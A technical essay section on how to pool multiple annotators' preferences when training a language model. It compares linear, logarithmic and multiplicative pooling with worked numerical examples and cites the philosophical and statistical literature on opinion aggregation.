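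The case for averaging is disputed even for beliefs. Pettigrew applies his argument only to summaries of what a group's members think, not to what they jointly know, as when two historians have each found one of two documents that together would prove a theory. Kinney (2022), in *Why Average When You Can Stack?*, replies that if accuracy is all that matters, a group should, where possible, combine the statistical models behind its members' probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew also report that if two experts might disagree, no consistent set of prior beliefs can justify both adopting either expert's probability on hearing it alone and adopting the average on hearing both.

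### Independence and shared evidence

Averaging can create correlations that none of the annotators' models contain. Suppose annotator 1's model writes formally 90% of the time and cites sources 90% of the time, and the two features are independent. Annotator 2's model does each 10% of the time, also independently. In the equal-weight pool, each feature occurs 50% of the time. Both occur together 41% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent.

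Many writers object that linear pooling fails to preserve independence. Pettigrew replies with the example of a coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, when one doesn't know which. One knows the tosses are independent, yet seeing heads on the first should raise one's probability of heads on the second from 0.5 to 0.82. The formal response in the pooled model is likewise evidence that annotator 1 was randomly chosen. For a policy, this seems harmless and even keeps each response consistent with one person's taste. It is more worrying for beliefs, and Elkin and Pettigrew's later book treats it as a real drawback. But it is no reason to prefer the main rivals, geometric and multiplicative pooling. Dietrich and List point out that these also fail to preserve independence, except when one person dictates the result.

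New evidence poses a different problem. Suppose a fact-check that everyone accepts halves the likelihood of C, so C's reward falls by log 2, or about 0.69, for both annotators. The developer can average the old posteriors and then update, or update each posterior and then average.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool before the evidence | 0.360 | 0.280 | 0.360 |
| Pool first, then update | 0.439 | 0.341 | 0.220 |
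| Update first, then pool | 0.369 | 0.357 | 0.274 |

Linear pooling therefore violates external Bayesianity, the requirement that the order should make no difference, which is the main attraction of logarithmic pooling.

The difference arises because updating the pool also shifts weight between the annotators. Annotator 1 gave the evidence a total probability of 0.70 + 0.28 + 0.02/2 = 0.99, and annotator 2 gave it 0.02 + 0.28 + 0.70/2 = 0.65. Raiffa proved in 1968 that pooling first is equivalent to multiplying each person's weight by the probability they gave the evidence, rescaling the weights, and then averaging the updated distributions. Annotator 1's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.604, and annotator 2's falls to 0.396. Averaging the updated distributions with these weights gives A a probability of 0.439, the same as pooling first.

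Pettigrew thinks weights should move this way because it rewards whoever predicted the evidence better. Julia Staffel, a philosopher, objects that the shifts can be far too large. Suppose two pollsters, Nate and Ann, have equally good records over long careers. Ann gives some event a probability of 0.8, Nate gives it 0.2, and it happens. That one prediction moves their weights from equal to 0.8 for Ann and 0.2 for Nate. Pettigrew answers that one good prediction from Nate can reverse the shift. He adds that ordinary Bayesian reasoning behaves the same way. Suppose someone knows that a coin's chance of heads is either 20% or 80%, and 500 of 1,000 tosses have landed heads. They should go from considering the two chances equally likely to being 80% confident in one of them after a single further toss.

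This defence works for pollsters, whose probabilities are forecasts. Annotator 2's 0.65 is a forecast only if the 0.70 for C expressed a belief that C was correct. If annotator 2 just favours C's side of the question, pooling first cuts their influence by a fifth for that preference. A developer who wants annotators to have equal influence should therefore update each posterior first and keep the weights equal. The developer also has to commit to that order in advance, or anyone who controls when the fact-check arrives can change the result.

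## Logarithmic pooling: averaging the annotators' log-probabilities

With logarithmic pooling, it makes no difference whether the fact-check arrives before or after the developer pools. The rule averages the logarithms of the annotators' probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. Averaging logarithms amounts to taking a geometric mean, so the pool is

π(y) = c · π1(y)^w1 · … · πn(y)^wn.

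The weights are again nonnegative and sum to one. The geometric means add up to less than one unless all the annotators agree, so the constant c scales them up to form a probability distribution.

For annotators 1 and 2 with equal weights, the geometric mean is √(0.70 × 0.02) = 0.118 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.118 for C. These add up to 0.517, and dividing each by that total gives (0.229, 0.542, 0.229). Response B, the least probable under linear pooling, is now the most probable.

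### Averaging rewards

Annotator i's posterior is πi = π0·exp(ri/β)/Zi, where Zi is the total that makes it add up to one. Putting this into the product gives

π1^w1 · … · πn^wn = π0^(w1 + … + wn) · exp(Σ wi·ri/β) / (Z1^w1 · … · Zn^wn).

Because the weights sum to one, π0 appears exactly once. The Zi do not depend on the response, so they vanish into the constant c:

π(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(Σ wi·ri(y)/β).

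This is the optimum of the standard training objective for the reward Σ wi·ri. Training one model on the average of the annotators' rewards therefore has the same target as training a model for each annotator and pooling them logarithmically. In the running example, the average rewards are −1.78 for A, −0.92 for B and −1.78 for C, which give B the same probability, 0.542.

The results of logarithmic and linear pooling differ more as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, each annotator's own model gives that annotator's favourite response almost every time. The linear pool produces A and C about half the time each, and B about once in 10,000 responses. The logarithmic pool produces B 99.96% of the time.

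A minority also affects the logarithmic pool differently from the linear one. If 90% of annotators have annotator 1's preferences and 10% have annotator 2's, the logarithmic pool is (0.614, 0.350, 0.036). The minority's favourite, C, gets less than half of the 0.088 that linear pooling would give it. The minority's influence mostly raises B, from 0.28 to 0.35. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, warn that the pooled distribution depends heavily on the weights.

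Logarithmic pooling preserves unanimity when the annotators agree on the whole distribution, but it violates eventwise independence. Both annotators give B a probability of 0.28, but the pool gives it 0.542. Their disagreement about A and C lowers the averages for those two, and the constant c then scales everything up so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Disagreement about wording has a similar effect. Suppose B can be worded in two ways, and annotator 1's model assigns them probabilities of 0.24 and 0.04, while annotator 2's assigns 0.04 and 0.24. Both annotators still give B 0.28 in total, but its pooled probability falls from 0.542 to 0.453. Linear pooling would leave it at 0.28 either way. A developer who pools logarithmically over exact texts therefore penalises compromises that people phrase differently, even if nobody cares much about the phrasing.

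As with linear pooling, pooling token by token produces a different distribution from pooling whole responses. Averaging the models' log-probabilities for the next token and rescaling after each token ignores what comes later. Pooling whole responses also gives less probability to openings after which the annotators' models would diverge.

### Updating on shared evidence

In 1964, the statistician Albert Madansky proposed external Bayesianity, the requirement that the order of updating and pooling make no difference. His RAND memorandum, *Externally Bayesian Groups*, presents it as an axiom of group rationality, under which the group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian.

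The proof for logarithmic pooling takes one line. Let L(y) be the likelihood of the shared evidence given response y. Updating multiplies each πi by L, up to a constant, so the pool of the updated distributions is proportional to

(π1·L)^w1 · … · (πn·L)^wn = π1^w1 · … · πn^wn · L^(w1 + … + wn).

The weights sum to one, so the last factor is L, and the right-hand side is the old pool updated on the evidence. The fact-check that halves the likelihood of C gives (0.259, 0.612, 0.129) whether we update before or after pooling. The evidence adds the same amount to every annotator's reward for C, so it adds that amount to the average reward.

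With logarithmic pooling, it also doesn't matter whether the developer removes a forbidden response before or after pooling. Suppose the model must never produce C. With linear pooling, the developer gets A 56% of the time by removing C after pooling, but 39% of the time by removing it from each annotator's posterior first. The logarithmic pool gives A 30% of the time in both cases, because its odds between A and B are the geometric mean of the annotators' odds, 5 to 2 and 1 to 14, which removing C doesn't change. Roche (2019), in *Composite Bayesian inference*, calls this property invariance by hypothesis elimination and considers it essential.

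Updating also leaves the annotators' weights unchanged, whereas under linear pooling it shifts them. A panel of forecasters that wants to reward good predictions therefore has to adjust the weights separately.

Logarithmic pooling also avoids the artificial correlation between formal writing and citing sources that linear pooling produced. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) show in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* that if every distribution splits into a product of the same separate parts, so does the logarithmic pool. If formality and citations are independent in both models and are the only features described, the pooled model writes formally half the time, cites sources half the time, and does both 25% of the time. Logarithmic pooling can still break the independence of two events that are independent in every model when the full distributions don't split in this way.

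### What singles out the rule

External Bayesianity implies logarithmic pooling only under further conditions. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that logarithmic pooling is the only externally Bayesian rule "under certain regularity conditions". Koliander and colleagues give a version that explicitly adds the likelihood principle, under which the pooled probability of a response depends only on the annotators' individual probabilities for that response, up to a constant that rescales the whole distribution. Eventwise independence is a much stronger condition because it allows no such rescaling and applies to every set of responses.

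Without the extra condition, other rules are also externally Bayesian. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) describes all the externally Bayesian rules and gives conditions under which only the geometric average remains. As Dietrich and List explain, the other rules include geometric averages whose weights depend on the annotators' distributions. The weights only have to stay the same when everyone updates on the same evidence.

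Such rules can be sensible. Shared evidence adds the same function to every annotator's reward, so it leaves the differences between their rewards unchanged. A developer could compute weights from those differences, for example by giving less weight to an annotator whose rewards are far from everyone else's. The resulting rule still satisfies external Bayesianity and preserves unanimity. Dietrich and List regard the axioms that exclude it as technical and "arguably not independently compelling". They conclude that logarithmic pooling still lacks a fully convincing axiomatic foundation.

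*A theory of Bayesian groups* (Dietrich, 2019) largely removes this gap. The earlier theorems assume that evidence makes responses more or less likely but never rules one out. Dietrich allows the likelihood to be zero for some responses and requires updating and pooling to commute for that evidence too. He adds two mild conditions, that the pool is uniform whenever every annotator's distribution is uniform, and that it varies continuously with the annotators' distributions. If there are more than two possible responses and at least one has positive probability under every annotator, the only rules that meet these requirements are geometric averages with fixed weights that sum to one.

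Evidence that excludes C shows why the weights can no longer vary. Once C is excluded, only the annotators' odds between A and B remain. Two groups that differed only about C are now identical, so the rule must have given them the same pooled odds between A and B before the evidence arrived. Weights that depended on anyone's opinion of C would generally violate this requirement. Graded evidence, such as the fact-check, is still needed to determine the sum of the weights, because all-or-nothing evidence uses only 0 and 1, which stay the same when raised to any positive power. Developers forbid some responses and only discourage others, so it is reasonable to ask for a pooling rule that handles both kinds of evidence.

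### The argument from scale

Another reason to multiply the annotators' likelihoods is that each reward is defined only up to an additive constant. Annotator i's likelihood is ℓi(y) = exp(ri(y)/β), so adding a constant to ri multiplies ℓi by a constant. This does not affect the annotator's choices or posterior, so the pooling rule should not depend on these constants, even when they differ between annotators.

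Suppose the rule also works response by response. The group's likelihood for y is then h(ℓ1(y), …, ℓn(y)) for some positive function h, the same for every response, and the pool is proportional to π0 times this. If someone multiplies the annotators' likelihoods by k1, …, kn, the group's likelihoods may all change by a common factor, but the ratios between responses must stay the same. So for all positive inputs,

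h(k1·x1, …, kn·xn) = C(k1, …, kn) · h(x1, …, xn).

Setting every x to 1 shows that C(k1, …, kn) is h(k1, …, kn)/h(1, …, 1). Dividing h by h(1, …, 1) to get a function g gives the multiplicative form of Cauchy's equation:

g(k1·x1, …, kn·xn) = g(k1, …, kn) · g(x1, …, xn).

Taking logarithms of the inputs and outputs turns this into the additive equation behind linear pooling. Its solutions are weighted sums, provided that the rule is regular, for example that small changes in the inputs cause only small changes in the output. Undoing the logarithms gives

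h(x1, …, xn) = constant · x1^w1 · … · xn^wn.

The exponents cannot be negative if raising an annotator's reward for a response must never lower the response's pooled probability. External Bayesianity requires that updating on any shared evidence give the same result before or after pooling, so the exponents must also sum to one. Updating before pooling multiplies every ℓi(y) by L(y), and so multiplies the group's likelihood by L(y) raised to the sum of the exponents, while updating after pooling multiplies it by L(y) once. A developer who drops this requirement can instead set each exponent to one and sum the rewards, which treats annotators as independent witnesses.

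Averaging the likelihoods themselves fails the test. With A's reward at 0 for annotator 1 and C's at 0 for annotator 2, the average gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.36, 0.28 and 0.36. Adding 2.3 to all of annotator 2's rewards doesn't change that annotator's preferences, but it multiplies their likelihoods by about ten and changes the result to about (0.08, 0.28, 0.64). Linear pooling avoids this by normalising each posterior before averaging, but it then can't score a response from that response's rewards alone, since each Zi also depends on the annotator's rewards for all the others. Scoring each response by its lowest reward from any annotator also fails, because after adding 5 to annotator 2's rewards, only annotator 1's would affect the result.

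The argument covers only constants added to a reward, not constants that multiply it. If annotator 1's rewards double, the logarithmic pool becomes (0.375, 0.561, 0.063). Under the Bradley–Terry model, doubled rewards mean more consistent choices, so annotator 1 now picks A over B 86% of the time instead of 71%. Annotator 1 may have a stronger preference, but could just as well be reading the responses more carefully. Averaging rewards treats consistency as strength of preference and gives the more consistent annotator more influence.

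Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, gives an example in which the size of one agent's reward gap decides the outcome. That agent has a quarter of the influence and prefers a first response to a second by a gap of 6. Two others, who together have the remaining three quarters, prefer the second by a gap of 1. The weighted rewards favour the first response by 1.5 to 0.75. If the first agent's gap were 3, the responses would tie. But an annotator with a gap of 3 picks the first response 95% of the time, and one with a gap of 6 picks it 99.8% of the time, so telling them apart takes many comparisons. In Vojnović's variant that uses only the probabilities of winning a comparison, the second response wins.

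### Two means from one objective

Logarithmic pooling is immune to the most serious objection to linear pooling, that both annotators would be better off with a different distribution. Annotator i's shortfall on the training objective is β·KL(π, πi), as before. If π̄ is the logarithmic pool and c its rescaling constant, the weighted average of the divergences is

Σ wi·KL(π, πi) = KL(π, π̄) + log c.

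The term log c does not depend on π, so the average shortfall is smallest when π = π̄. In the running example this minimum is 0.66, compared with 0.80 for the linear pool. As long as every annotator has a positive weight, any other distribution is worse than π̄ for at least one of them, because its average shortfall is larger. Linear pooling minimises the same average with the arguments of the divergence reversed.

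Vojnović derives both means from a single objective. Each agent in his network revises its policy to maximise the weighted average, over its neighbours, of the probability that its response beats the neighbour's, minus β times the weighted average of the KL divergences from the neighbours' policies. The first average is the probability of beating an opponent drawn from the arithmetic mean of the neighbours' policies. By the formula above, the second is the divergence from their geometric mean, apart from a constant. The arithmetic mean is therefore right when the group supplies the model's opponents, and the geometric mean when the model should stay close to the group.

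Vojnović's agents repeat this step many times. When the rewards come from a fixed outside standard, and each agent replaces its reference model in every round with the geometric mean of its neighbours' current models, the rewards accumulate. If one response has the highest weighted total reward, all the agents end up producing only that response. An agent's weight in the total is its share of long-run influence in the network, divided by its β. Under this process, annotators 1 and 2 would end up producing only B. In an experiment, three language models trained on three attributes of a human-rated dataset settled on the response with the highest weighted total. Keeping π0 fixed, as standard training does, prevents this collapse to a single response.

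*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) shows that the choice of mean also follows from how one scores forecasts. For a proper scoring rule, let g be the gradient of an honest forecaster's expected score with respect to their probabilities. The paper matches each rule with the pool whose g is the weighted average of the experts' g. For the quadratic score, g is twice the probability, so the pool averages probabilities. For the logarithmic score, g is one plus the logarithm of the probability, so the pool averages logarithms.

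Their justification uses an intermediary who receives a score for one forecast and pays each expert i a share wi of the score that the expert's own forecast would have earned. With the logarithmic score, the intermediary's profit when y is correct is log π(y) − Σ wi·log πi(y). If the intermediary reports the logarithmic pool, the profit is log c whichever response is correct, which is 0.66 in the running example. The linear pool earns 1.11 if A or C is correct and 0 if B is. No forecast can guarantee more than log c, because it would have to give every response a higher probability than the logarithmic pool does, and the probabilities must sum to 1.

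Pettigrew's argument from accuracy favours linear pooling even under the logarithmic score, because he compares forecasts by what each member expects. Neyman and Roughgarden compare them by the worst outcome. Accuracy therefore settles the choice of pooling rule only once we decide from whose point of view to assess it. Neyman and Roughgarden also describe the choice of scoring rule as a value judgement. The difference between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 is large under the logarithmic score but very small under the quadratic score. For a model that answers millions of questions, a tenfold change in how often it gives a dangerous answer matters a great deal, which is a reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

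Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask whether joining a group can benefit every member. They treat the components of a neural network as agents whose utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability they give it. An agent benefits if its expected utility is higher under the pool than under its own distribution. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit some agents without harming others, and that the same holds for logarithmic pooling with two agents and two outcomes. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can make every agent strictly better off.

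For example, two agents might have the distributions (0.7, 0.299, 0.001) and (0.7, 0.001, 0.299). They share a favourite, and each nearly excludes the other's second choice. The logarithmic pool, (0.953, 0.024, 0.024), raises each agent's expected utility from −0.62 to −0.53. Annotators 1 and 2 have no common favourite, and both lose by pooling. The theorem also covers only expected reward, not the penalty for leaving the reference model. With that penalty included, no pool can be better for an annotator than that annotator's own posterior.

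### Near-vetoes

If an annotator with positive weight gives a response zero probability, the logarithmic pool does too. A very small probability has nearly the same effect. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) pool one expert who gives an outcome 0.1% with another who gives it 50%. The result is about 3%, compared with 25% under linear pooling.

This is desirable for the poison instructions from the previous section, to which one annotator in a hundred gave a probability of one half. If the only two responses are "usable instructions" and "anything else", and the other annotators give usable instructions a probability of one in a million, the logarithmic pool gives them a probability of about 1.15 in a million. Averaging the probabilities directly would give about 1 in 200.

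An annotator can also block a response to which nobody else objects, and this is easier when β is small. Suppose 99 annotators are indifferent between two responses and the hundredth rejects one of them 99% of the time, a reward gap of 4.6. At β = 1, the pooled probability of the rejected response falls only from 50% to 49%. At β = 0.01, it falls to 1%. Deferring to the only person who cares seems reasonable here, but less so if the objection rests on prejudice or if the response is medical information that a small group wants nobody to have. Linear pooling gives no group the power to block a response, but it guarantees each group a share of the responses, which logarithmic pooling generally does not.

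Small samples can create vetoes that no annotator intended. If an annotator rejects a response in all three comparisons that include it, the Bradley–Terry fit keeps improving as that response's reward falls towards negative infinity. The developer needs to bound the rewards, or use a prior that pulls them towards each other, so that one annotator's three choices don't override everyone else's.

Annotators can also create vetoes on purpose. If annotator 1 exaggerates by reporting double their true rewards, their true expected reward from the equal-weight pool rises from −1.31 to −0.74. If they claim never to accept anything but A, the pool approaches A alone, whereas under linear pooling the same claim would raise A's probability only to 0.51. Exaggeration does less damage when both annotators do it. If both double their rewards, the effect is the same as halving β, and B's probability rises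 to 0.74.

Neyman and Roughgarden defend the near-veto for forecasters by assuming calibration, meaning that events an expert gives a 0.1% chance happen once in a thousand times. A calibrated expert needs strong evidence to say 0.1% but may have none when saying 50%. The two show that without calibration, no method of learning the weights from experience can be safe, because one confident mistake can add more loss than later success can make up for. Assuming calibration, they construct a method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed weights. This defence does not apply to annotators' posteriors, which are not predictions and so can be neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

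Koliander and colleagues describe a family of pooling rules that raise the distributions to a power α, average them, then take the corresponding root and rescale. Linear pooling has α = 1, logarithmic pooling is the limit as α approaches zero, and values in between give intermediate rules. At α = 0.5 the running example gives (0.315, 0.369, 0.315), so B is still the most probable response. A zero from one annotator no longer excludes a response under this rule, but the rule is not externally Bayesian.

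Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, argue that the veto is desirable. They consider people who share a prior, each learn a private fact and then announce their full posteriors. Suppose there are four equally likely states. One person learns that the truth is state 1, 2 or 3, and another learns that it is state 1 or 4. Together, these facts imply that it is state 1. The logarithmic pool gives state 1 all the probability, because each of the other states is given zero probability by one of the two people. The linear pool still gives some probability to states 2, 3 and 4.

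Baccelli and Stewart prove that in this setting logarithmic pooling always gives the same result as conditioning the prior on everyone's facts together, and that linear pooling does so only when everyone has learned the same thing. Logarithmic pooling works because, among the states that nobody has excluded, every posterior has the same proportions as the prior, and so does their geometric mean. The weights therefore make no difference, as long as none is zero.

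In the Bayesian reading, annotators share a prior, since each posterior starts from π0. But finite rewards never reduce a response's probability to zero. Any private knowledge an annotator has usually makes a response look better or worse without ruling it out, and averaging the log-probabilities then dilutes what each annotator knows.

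## Multiplying likelihoods: annotators as independent witnesses

Averaging dilutes annotators' evidence because it counts ten pieces as one. If each annotator has separate evidence about a single truth, we should multiply the likelihoods so that the evidence accumulates. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Pooling, Products, and Priors* gives the example of two friends who want to know a coin's chance of landing heads. Both start with a uniform prior, and each tosses the coin 20 times in private. One gets 5 heads and the other gets 15. Averaging their distributions leaves two humps, one near 25% and one near 75%. Multiplying them gives exactly the distribution someone would reach after seeing 20 heads in 40 tosses. The geometric average also peaks at 50%, but it is as spread out as if the friends had made only 20 tosses between them.

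Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, derives the rule in general. Suppose that exactly one response is correct, that every annotator starts from π0, and that annotator i then privately observes some evidence Ei. If the observations are independent given which response is correct, Bayes' rule gives

P(y | E1, …, En) ∝ π0(y) · P(E1 | y) · … · P(En | y).

Bayes' rule also makes each P(Ei | y) proportional to πi(y)/π0(y). Substituting this gives

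π(y) ∝ π1(y) · … · πn(y) / π0(y)^(n−1).

The group needs only each person's opinion before and after their own observations, so a juror who noticed a suspicious smile doesn't have to explain what was suspicious about it.

For annotators 1 and 2, the products of the likelihoods are 1/35 for A, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for B, and 1/35 for C. Rescaling gives (0.132, 0.737, 0.132). B gets more than the 0.542 it received under logarithmic pooling, because each annotator's evidence against the other's favourite now counts in full.

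### The axiom behind multiplication

Dietrich and List express the idea as an axiom called individualwise Bayesianity, which requires evidence to have the same effect whether one person receives it before pooling or the group receives it after pooling. Suppose only annotator 1 reads the fact-check that halves the likelihood of C. The result should be the same as if annotator 1 had read it after pooling and then told everyone. Otherwise, anyone who controls when people learn things can manipulate the outcome. Logarithmic pooling violates this axiom. C's probability falls from 0.229 to 0.174 if annotator 1 reads the fact-check before pooling, but to 0.129 if the group reads it afterwards.

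Dietrich and List prove that the only rules that satisfy the axiom are the multiplicative ones,

P = c · P0 · P1 · … · Pn,

where P0 is a fixed calibrating distribution and c makes the total one. They assume that every probability is positive.

One direction is easy to prove. If annotator i receives evidence with likelihood L, Pi becomes Pi·L, up to a constant, so the product gains a factor of L, just as it would if we updated the pool on L.

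For the other direction, suppose a pooling rule satisfies the axiom. Let U be the uniform distribution, and let P0 be the pool when every annotator holds U. Since U is constant, updating it on evidence with likelihood function P1 gives P1. If annotator 1 receives this evidence while everyone else still holds U, then by the axiom the pool becomes P0 updated on the same evidence, which is proportional to P0·P1. If annotator 2 then receives evidence with likelihood P2, the pool becomes proportional to P0·P1·P2. After n steps, the annotators hold P1, …, Pn and the pool is proportional to P0·P1·…·Pn.

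Unlike the theorem behind linear pooling, this one also holds with only two responses. Each annotator's evidence must move the pool as far as it would move any one person, so the theorem allows no weights, and only P0 remains to be chosen.

### Counting the prior once

Dietrich and List choose P0 by considering a group in which nobody has learned anything. Everyone still holds π0, so the pool should be π0 too. This requires π0 ∝ P0·π0^n, and therefore P0 ∝ π0^(1−n). Since each πi is proportional to π0·exp(ri/β), the pool is

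π ∝ π0^(1−n) · π0^n · exp(Σ ri/β) = π0 · exp(Σ ri/β).

*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) describes a case that needs this correction. Three friends in Southern California each think Saturday will be sunny with probability 0.8, only because 80% of days there are sunny. Multiplying their probabilities and rescaling gives 0.985, although none of them knows anything about Saturday in particular. Dividing twice by the shared default brings the answer back to 0.8.

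A developer who multiplies the output distributions of ten separately trained models would make the same mistake. Suppose the reference model gives one response twice the probability of another, and all ten annotators like the two equally. The uncorrected product favours the first response by 1,024 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. The developer can correct this because they know π0 and can divide out its nine extra factors. People who combine opinions without knowing each other's priors cannot do this, and Pettigrew and Weisberg show that the product then amounts to multiplying the priors and updating the result on everyone's evidence.

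A person's final opinion shows which way their evidence points only when compared with their prior. In one of Dietrich's examples, two jurors are each 75% sure that a defendant is guilty. If both started at 50%, the group should be 90% sure. If both started at 90%, each has found evidence of innocence, and the group should be only 50% sure. Multiplicative pooling therefore violates unanimity preservation, since the pooled opinion can differ from the one everyone holds. For example, if two annotators both hold annotator 1's posterior, (0.70, 0.28, 0.02), their pooled posterior is (0.861, 0.138, 0.001). Easwaran and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement "synergy" and count it as an advantage over averaging.

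### One witness or n

The multiplicative pool adds up the annotators' rewards, and the equal-weight logarithmic pool averages them. The difference is a matter of scale:

Σ ri / β = (Σ ri / n) / (β/n).

Summing n rewards at β is therefore the same as averaging them at β/n. In the running example, averaging at β = 0.5 also gives B a probability of 0.737. So the choice of β determines whether n annotators count as one witness or as n. If a developer averages the rewards of 100 annotators and lowers β from 1 to 0.01 because the results look better, they are, perhaps unintentionally, counting the annotators as 100 witnesses.

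The two rules give different results when the number of annotators changes but β stays fixed. With ten annotators, half like annotator 1 and half like annotator 2, averaging at β = 1 still gives B a probability of 0.542, while summing gives it 0.9996. If some prompts in a dataset have two annotators and others have twenty, no single β makes the rules agree. Summing moves the model much further from π0 on the prompts with twenty. That is reasonable if extra annotators provide extra evidence, but not if the developer just happened to assign more people to those prompts.

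Summing also strengthens near-vetoes. In the earlier example of one objector among 100 annotators, summing cuts the rejected response's probability to 1% at β = 1, whereas averaging left it at 49%. The lower probability is better if the objector is the only one who knows that the response contains a dangerous error.

### Evidence that annotators share

Multiplication goes wrong when annotators have already used the same evidence. Suppose both annotators have read the fact-check that halves the likelihood of C.

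| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative pool before the evidence | 0.132 | 0.737 | 0.132 |
| Pool first, then update | 0.141 | 0.789 | 0.070 |
| Update first, then pool | 0.146 | 0.818 | 0.036 |

If the annotators update before pooling, the fact-check counts twice, and C's odds against the other responses fall by a factor of four instead of two. With ten annotators, the odds would fall by a factor of 1,024. Multiplicative pooling therefore lacks external Bayesianity, the property that makes logarithmic pooling attractive.

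The developer can correct for shared evidence by treating it as part of the prior. If L is the likelihood of that evidence, the developer divides the product of the annotators' posteriors by (π0·L)^(n−1) instead of π0^(n−1), so that L counts only once. But the developer has to know what evidence the annotators shared, and can't infer this from their posteriors alone.

Evidence shared by only some of the annotators is harder to handle. In Dietrich's example, one juror has heard one witness, a second has heard another, and a third has heard both. His solution combines opinions step by step, each time dividing by the opinion that the overlapping evidence alone would support. Every subgroup with evidence of its own must therefore meet and work out what that evidence implies. Twenty annotators can form more than a million subgroups, so the method is practical only when few of those subgroups share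 evidence.

### Modelling the annotators' reports

A fully Bayesian modeller treats the annotators' reports as data instead of combining them with a pooling function. The modeller decides how probable each set of reports would be if each possible answer were true, then updates a prior on the reports received. Winkler developed this approach, later called "supra-Bayesian", in 1968, and Morris developed it in 1974. According to Koliander and colleagues, most of the early work assumed that the experts' errors have a joint Gaussian distribution with known correlations.

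Dietrich and List accept that a strict Bayesian may regard this as the only rational method, but they worry about where such a detailed model could come from and how a group could agree on it. Dietrich adds that agreeing on the model could be a harder pooling problem than the original one.

Under one simple model, Bayesian updating amounts to multiplying the reported probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, suppose the modeller expects an annotator's reported probability of "yes", q, to have density 2q if the answer is yes and 2(1 − q) if it is no. A report of q then multiplies the odds of "yes" by q/(1 − q), so a report of 80% multiplies them by four. Easwaran and colleagues show that the equivalence holds for this model, among others. They call the multiplication rule "upco", short for "updating on the credences of others", and offer it as a shortcut for people who cannot carry out the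 full calculation.

One can also estimate annotators' reliability from their own reports, without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene introduced the standard method in 1979, for doctors who classify the same patients. In their model, each patient has an unknown true class, and each doctor has a certain probability of reporting each class given the true one. An algorithm alternates between estimating the true classes from the reports and estimating each doctor's error rates from those estimates.

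The model assumes that the doctors' errors are independent given the true class, so their likelihoods multiply. On a yes-or-no question with equal error rates for both answers, an annotator who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of the answer they give by 9, and one who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. One 90% annotator therefore outweighs five 60% annotators who all give the opposite answer, since 1.5^5 is about 7.6.

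For comparisons between responses, one can give all the annotators the same reward function r but different reliabilities si:

P(annotator i prefers y to y') = σ(si·(r(y) − r(y'))).

An annotator with si = 0 chooses at random. An annotator with a negative si tends to choose the worse response, so the model counts their choices in reverse. Easwaran and colleagues propose a similar reversal for film critics with reliably bad taste. This reversal is dangerous when annotators just want different things. If 90% of annotators have annotator 1's preferences and 10% have annotator 2's, the shared reward mostly follows the majority, and the best-fitting reliability for the minority is negative. The model then treats a minority annotator's choice of C over A as evidence that A is better. It assumes a single truth, so it has no other way to account for people who consistently disagree.

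### Updating on one annotator at a time

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, justify adding rewards without a probability model of the annotators. They start from a loss function, which measures how badly a hypothesis fits each observation, and require that updating on observations one by one give the same result as updating on their total loss. The updated distribution must then be proportional to the prior times exp(−w · total loss), where w is a positive number. If annotator i's loss for response y is −ri(y) and w = 1/β, this is the multiplicative pool. The framework assumes that losses add up, but not that annotators are independent. It leaves w open, so it cannot determine how many independent witnesses the annotators amount to.

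Rewards also add up when a developer uses each trained model as the reference model for the next round, much as they did in Vojnović's network. Training on annotator 1's reward and then on annotator 2's has the target π0·exp((r1 + r2)/β). A developer who retrains this way every month adds up the monthly rewards, even if each month's reward is an average.

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, base an argument for upco on the order in which someone consults other people. In their example, candidates X and Y are running for different seats, and a reader's initial probabilities are 0.3 that both win, 0.1 that only X does, 0.2 that only Y does, and 0.4 that neither does. The reader therefore gives X a 40% chance of winning, while an equally well-informed columnist gives X 80%. The reader combines the two numbers and then adjusts other beliefs to fit, leaving probabilities conditional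 on X's winning or losing unchanged. A second columnist then gives Y a 60% chance.

With upco, the reader ends up with a probability of 0.62 that both win, whichever column comes first. With simple averaging, the probability is 0.456 if the reader starts with the column about X and 0.479 if the reader starts with the one about Y. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule that always makes the order irrelevant, given four conditions:

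- The combined probability changes continuously with the reader's.
- If the columnist says 50%, the combined probability rises with the reader's.
- If both say 50%, the result is 50%.
- Swapping the reader's probability with the columnist's makes no difference.

Upco works because each column multiplies the reader's odds by a fixed number, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The order also wouldn't matter if the reader multiplied by the square root of the columnist's odds. That rule violates only the last condition, which Pettigrew and Weisberg describe as perhaps the most restrictive. In preference training, the condition would mean that the reference model and an annotator deserve equal influence, and there is no obvious reason they should. The argument from order therefore supports adding rewards but doesn't determine their scale.

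### Correlated annotators and false confidence

Suppose 100 annotators each start out 50% sure that a response is accurate and end up 55% sure. Multiplying their likelihoods gives odds of about 500 million to 1 that it is accurate. But if they all relied on the same search result, this near-certainty rests on one weak piece of evidence. Dietrich and List concede that individualwise Bayesianity loses its force when people's private information is correlated, because the joint likelihood is then not the product of the separate ones.

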